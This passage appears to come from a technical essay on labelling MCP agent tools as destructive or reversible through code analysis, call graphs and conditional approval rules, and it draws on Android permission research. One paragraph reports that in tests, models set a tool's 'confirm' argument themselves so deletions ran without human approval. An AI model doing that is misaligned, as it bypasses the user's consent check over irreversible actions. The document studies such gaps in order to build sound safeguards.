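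Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if clients asked about every tool whose author hadn't declared it read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. The share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that turned out to be non-destructive, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These tools aren't typical, because a rule-based search had flagged them all as possibly destructive. An inferred label has to reduce the prompts for non-destructive tools without letting many destructive calls through.

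### Effects that pass no check

Stowaway and PScout could rely on the permission checks that Google's developers had put in front of sensitive operations, but no one has to put such a check in front of an operation like `mail.purge()` in an agent tool.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. Android enforces permissions at fixed points in the system, however a developer writes an app. MCP has no such enforcement layer and no standard software kit with authorisation built in, so each server's developer decides whether and where to check authorisation. The researchers found that 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) lacked authorisation or let one caller reuse permission granted to another.

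Even a well-placed check might not help label a tool, because it usually tests who is calling. For example, the mail provider checks the tool's credentials, but the same credentials may allow both archiving and permanent deletion.

An analyst who has no checks to search for may look for suspicious words instead. Yao and colleagues built a program to find tools for their sample, not to label them. It looked at verbs, annotations, descriptions and signs of a confirmation step, but didn't trace what the tools' code could reach. When they listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had not flagged 83% of the destructive ones. A similar search could easily miss `tidy_thread`, whose name and description sound harmless.

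The Android approach works better for what a tool does on the user's own computer than for what it does on a remote server. Deleting a file, starting a program and opening a connection all go through the operating system, so a tester can record them there, as Huang, Huang and Milani Fard do with mcp-sec-audit. But if a tool works on a mail account on a remote server, the tester may see only encrypted traffic to the same address, whether the tool reads, archives or deletes a thread.

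### Any library, command or service

One map of Android 4.0 worked for every app on that version because they all used the same framework. But an agent tool can use any library its author chooses, and each library needs its own entries in the map.

The map has to cover a great many libraries, because it must describe calls at a level where reading and deleting still look different. Tracing each library's code down to Python's standard functions and mapping only those would remove the difference the mail tool's label needs, since `mail.read()`, `mail.move()` and `mail.purge()` might all end in the same function for sending a network request.

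Shell commands and requests to other programs caused only a few errors in the Android studies. Felt and colleagues traced two false warnings to `Runtime.exec` and found apps that asked other apps to act for them. Many agent tools, however, exist mainly to run such commands or make such requests. If a tool runs whatever command the model supplies, only the top class is a safe label for all its calls.

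Sometimes the analyst has no code to read. Li and Gao explain that a user sets up a local server by giving the client a command that starts it, whereas a remote server needs only a web address. A remote server's code stays on its operator's machines, and the operator can change it after someone has labelled the tool.

The mail tool has this problem even when it runs locally, because it sends a request to a service whose code is elsewhere. If the company's log started emailing everyone in a thread each time it received an entry, the post would belong in class 3, even though the tool's code had not changed.

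### Permissions and reversibility

Most Android permissions name a resource and a kind of access to it. WRITE_CONTACTS, for instance, covers both adding a contact and deleting one. A permission to change the user's mail would likewise let an app archive a thread or permanently delete it. So even a perfect map from code to permissions wouldn't separate class 2 from class 3.

The code often doesn't show whether an action can be undone, either. `mail.purge()` sounds final, but the provider may keep deleted mail for 30 days. Archiving a message with `mail.move()` can lead to its deletion if the user has set the archive folder to empty itself every night. Overwriting a file is reversible only if the folder has a backup. A map can record what usually happens, but the correct class may depend on settings that the analyst can't see.

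Results from Yao and colleagues suggest that consequences are harder to judge than program structure. They had two language models from different companies label 366 tools based on the tools' code. The models agreed on the type of confirmation for 95% of the tools and on whether a tool was destructive for 89%. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models' final label for confirmation type on 58 of the 60 tools. They were unsure whether four tools were destructive, and agreed with the models' final label on 51 of the other 56.

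### Calls that Python and JavaScript resolve at run time

Most of the Android studies dealt with Java, where a call names a method and variables have declared types. Analysts usually have less information to work with in Python and JavaScript.

*DyPyBench* (2024) compared call graphs from PyCG, a static analysis tool for Python, with the calls that ran during the projects' own tests. PyCG produced graphs for 39 of 50 projects, and they contained only 49% of the calls that ran. For labelling, that figure understates PyCG's coverage, because 59% of the called functions it missed were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from text, and few of these affect anything outside the program. About another 12% of the mismatches arose because PyCG and the tool that recorded the test runs gave the same function different names. The other misses amount to about 15% of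 the functions that the tests called.

A single call missing from a call graph can hide many functions. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) found this in *When Static Reachability Says No*, where they examined two Python command-line programs with the analysis tool Joern. Joern's call graphs showed 147 functions as unreachable, but 132 of them ran when the researchers used the programs. That rate doesn't apply to Python in general, because the researchers chose programs for which Joern's graphs disagreed with handmade ones.

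One of the programs, asciinema, selects its commands much as the mail tool selects its handler. It stores a class for each command and later calls the one that matches the user's input. When the researchers added four missing calls to the graph, 50 of the 113 functions it had wrongly excluded became reachable. Joern also failed a small test in which the code looked up a function in a table and called it, even though the lookup key was written in the code. The mail tool computes its key, which is a harder case to resolve.

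*CPyGraph* (2026) reports much better results from analysing compiled Python code. Its call graphs included every expected call in the developers' own test cases, with a precision of 98.9%. The tool completed its analysis of 2,462 of 2,500 real packages, which shows that it can handle ordinary code, but not that its graphs of that code are complete.

In JavaScript, `x[p]` refers to whichever property of `x` has the name stored in `p`. Libraries often use this to build their methods. Express, a library for web servers, creates `get`, `post` and similar methods in a loop over a list of names, so no line of its code defines `get` by name. An analysis can assume that a computed name might refer to any property, which adds many false calls, or it can ignore the name and miss real ones.

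*Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) offers a compromise between these options. Its method runs parts of the program in advance, records which functions end up under which names, and passes that information to the static analysis. Across 36 projects, the average share of observed calls that appeared in the graph rose from 75.9% to 88.1%, with only a small loss of precision. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) uses machine learning to predict missing calls in JavaScript libraries, and notes that even the most advanced existing methods miss calls and add false ones.

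The disadvantage of these languages relative to Java may be smaller than it seems. On Android, the 13 analysis tools that Samhi and colleagues tested missed an average of 61% of the methods that ran, partly because they overlooked places where Android starts an app's code. A Python agent tool marked with `@mcp.tool()` has an obvious starting point. But Huang, Dai and colleagues found that servers route requests to their tools in many different ways, often by looking up the code while running. In such a server, an analysis may not find where a tool's code starts.

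### Handling unresolved calls

The cautious rule is to put any tool with an unresolved call in the top class. Felt and colleagues could neither resolve nor dismiss some of the reflective calls in 105 of their 900 apps (12%). If the same were true of agent tools, this rule would make clients hold 12% of them for approval.

That is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the apps were Java programs from 2010 and the share would have been about a quarter without the researchers' extra work on unresolved calls.

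An analysis can often narrow the possibilities before applying the rule. In the mail tool, every name the lookup can produce begins with `do_`. If only `do_archive` and `do_delete` have that prefix, the analysis can add both to C and correctly assign class 3. If the author later removed `do_delete`, the label would fall to 2, whereas the cautious rule would leave it at 3. Laursen and colleagues mention JavaScript analyses that use known prefixes in this way.

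Calls missing from the map need a similar rule. An Android analyst can reasonably assume that an unlisted call needs no permission, since most framework methods don't. For labels, listing the harmless calls and putting everything else in class 3, the top class, would be safer. A forgotten entry for `mail.purge()` would then cause a prompt instead of an unapproved deletion. But someone would have to list a huge number of harmless calls, and until they did, many harmless tools would be in class 3.

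These rules work only if the analysis detects the gap. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried changing the verdict from "not reachable" to "unknown" when a function's name, its file or the graph around it suggested missing calls. This corrected 77 of the 132 wrong verdicts, but none of the five that concerned possible security flaws. In many of the uncorrected cases, the missing call was several steps earlier, where these signals couldn't detect it.

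A labelling analysis has an easier task because it starts from the tool and works forwards. It would reach `handler(thread_id)`, find no target and mark the call as unresolved. But some Python code runs a function without an explicit call, for example when it reads certain properties or enters a `with` block. These two forms accounted for 29 of the 73 missing calls in asciinema, and an analysis that looks only for unresolved call expressions would miss them.

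Analysis tools could also warn users when they give up on a piece of code. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, built a system that adds such warnings to existing tools:

1. It runs a set of programs and finds calls that the static graph lacks.
2. A language model looks for the cause in the analysis tool's own code.
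3. The system tests the explanation with a small program that reproduces the missing call, and with instrumentation that detects the pattern as the original program runs.
4. It inserts a warning at the place in the tool where the analysis fails.

The warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the problems in programs the system hadn't seen before. The researchers tested three Java tools, so the rate for Python could be quite different.

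They also had a coding agent rewrite programs to avoid the patterns that caused trouble, and it succeeded in 30 of 47 cases. The mail tool needs only a small change:

```
if action == "archive":
    do_archive(thread_id)
elif action == "delete":
    do_delete(thread_id)
```

Both calls are now explicit. If clients put unresolved calls in the top class, developers of harmless tools would have a reason to write code like this, because their users would see fewer prompts.

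### Labels that depend on the arguments

Even with a correct label, the mail tool asks for approval too often, because archiving a thread doesn't need it. A conditional label, similar to the conditional permissions that Aafer and colleagues derived with Arcade, would fix this:

| Value of `action` | Highest class | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| `archive` | 2 | Runs the call and keeps a record |
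| `delete` | 3 | Asks for approval |
| Anything else | Unknown | Asks for approval |

This is easier for agent tools than for Android apps. Arcade had to infer an app's arguments from its code and couldn't always do so. An MCP client has the actual arguments before it sends the call, so it only needs to compare `action` with the table.

Conditional labels don't help much when an argument can contain a whole program, such as a shell command or a database query. They also can't account for conditions hidden from the client, such as a server setting that turns archiving into deletion.

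An argument should lower the class only if it changes what the tool does. Some tools have a `confirm` argument that must be true before they delete anything, but the model can set it. Yao and colleagues tested this by asking agents to delete a note through a tool with such an argument. In one client and four agent-building kits, the model set the argument itself and no one had to approve the deletion.

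*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) applies a related idea to user consent. Its system, Conleash, lets users approve a bounded range of actions instead of a whole tool, and checks whether each new call falls inside that range. It decided correctly in 98.2% of steps in the Consent-Bench benchmark, and 15 of 16 users preferred it to approving whole tools or leaving the decision to a language model. Conleash still needs to determine what each call does, so it complements a map of consequences but doesn't replace one.

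### Maps from the owners of APIs

The mail provider is best placed to say what `mail.purge()` does. It knows whether it keeps a copy, for how long, and whether users can restore it. If it published a map of what its calls do, every tool that used them could use the same entries. The provider also has less reason than a tool's author to understate the consequences, because the author may want to spare users prompts.

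Providers' maps would probably have gaps, since Dawoud and Bugiel found that even Google's documentation of its own permissions was incomplete. A client that used these maps should therefore treat a missing entry as unknown. The map format would also need to express conditions, which Google's annotations can't do.

MCP authors have been slow to publish even simple labels. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step, with a wide margin of error (43% to 88%). *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) proposes requiring a tool's description to match its code before publication. It also recommends sandboxes or restricted permissions for tools whose behaviour is uncertain or risky. A registry could apply the same test to labels, but it would need a reliable way to infer them from code.

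### Confirming a label by running the tool

A tester could give the mail tool a practice mailbox, run it with different arguments and see what happens to the threads. If a thread disappears and the tester can't restore it, the tool belongs in class 3, even if the map or its author assigns it a different class.

Like the tests in Stowaway and DYNAMO, this one works in only one direction. It can raise a label but can't justify lowering one, because if the tester never tries `delete`, the tool will seem to make only reversible changes. The schema could help by listing the permitted values of `action`, but `tidy_thread` accepts any text.

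Testers also need a safe copy of whatever the tool changes. They can easily create a test mailbox, but for a tool that transfers money or places orders, they depend on the service to provide a test account, which may not behave exactly like a real one.

### What the code can add to a declaration

The strongest evidence for reading the code comes from the labels that Yao and colleagues checked by hand. In all five disagreements about destructiveness, the language models called a tool destructive when the people judged its action reversible or harmless. In this small sample, the models' mistakes would have caused unnecessary requests for approval rather than unapproved deletions.

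However, the conditions were favourable. The models received extracts containing the relevant code and could search the rest of the repository. The tools also came from the group that the rule-based search had flagged, so the result doesn't show how well the models would do with tools like `tidy_thread`, whose name and description don't suggest danger.

The risk also depends on how a client uses the inferred label. Under the cautious default that Yao and colleagues considered, 5.4% of the pairs would still lack approval because the tools' authors had declared them read-only or non-destructive. Some of those declarations, such as an email tool's, may be fair by MCP's definitions. If the map includes `mail.purge()` and the code contains a reachable call to it, a client can disregard the declaration and ask for approval. If the map lacks an entry for that call, the client is no worse off than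 if it had relied on the author's declaration alone.

Using the code to lower a label is riskier. If the analysis finds only reads in a tool without annotations, a client might want to skip the prompt, but one missing map entry or undetected call could then let an irreversible action through. The client would need evidence that the analysis resolved every call the tool can make and that the map lists them all. `show_thread` could meet that standard because it makes one explicit call, which the map includes. `tidy_thread` could qualify for a lower label when `action` is `archive`, but only if its author replaced the computed name and the company guaranteed what its log does with each entry.
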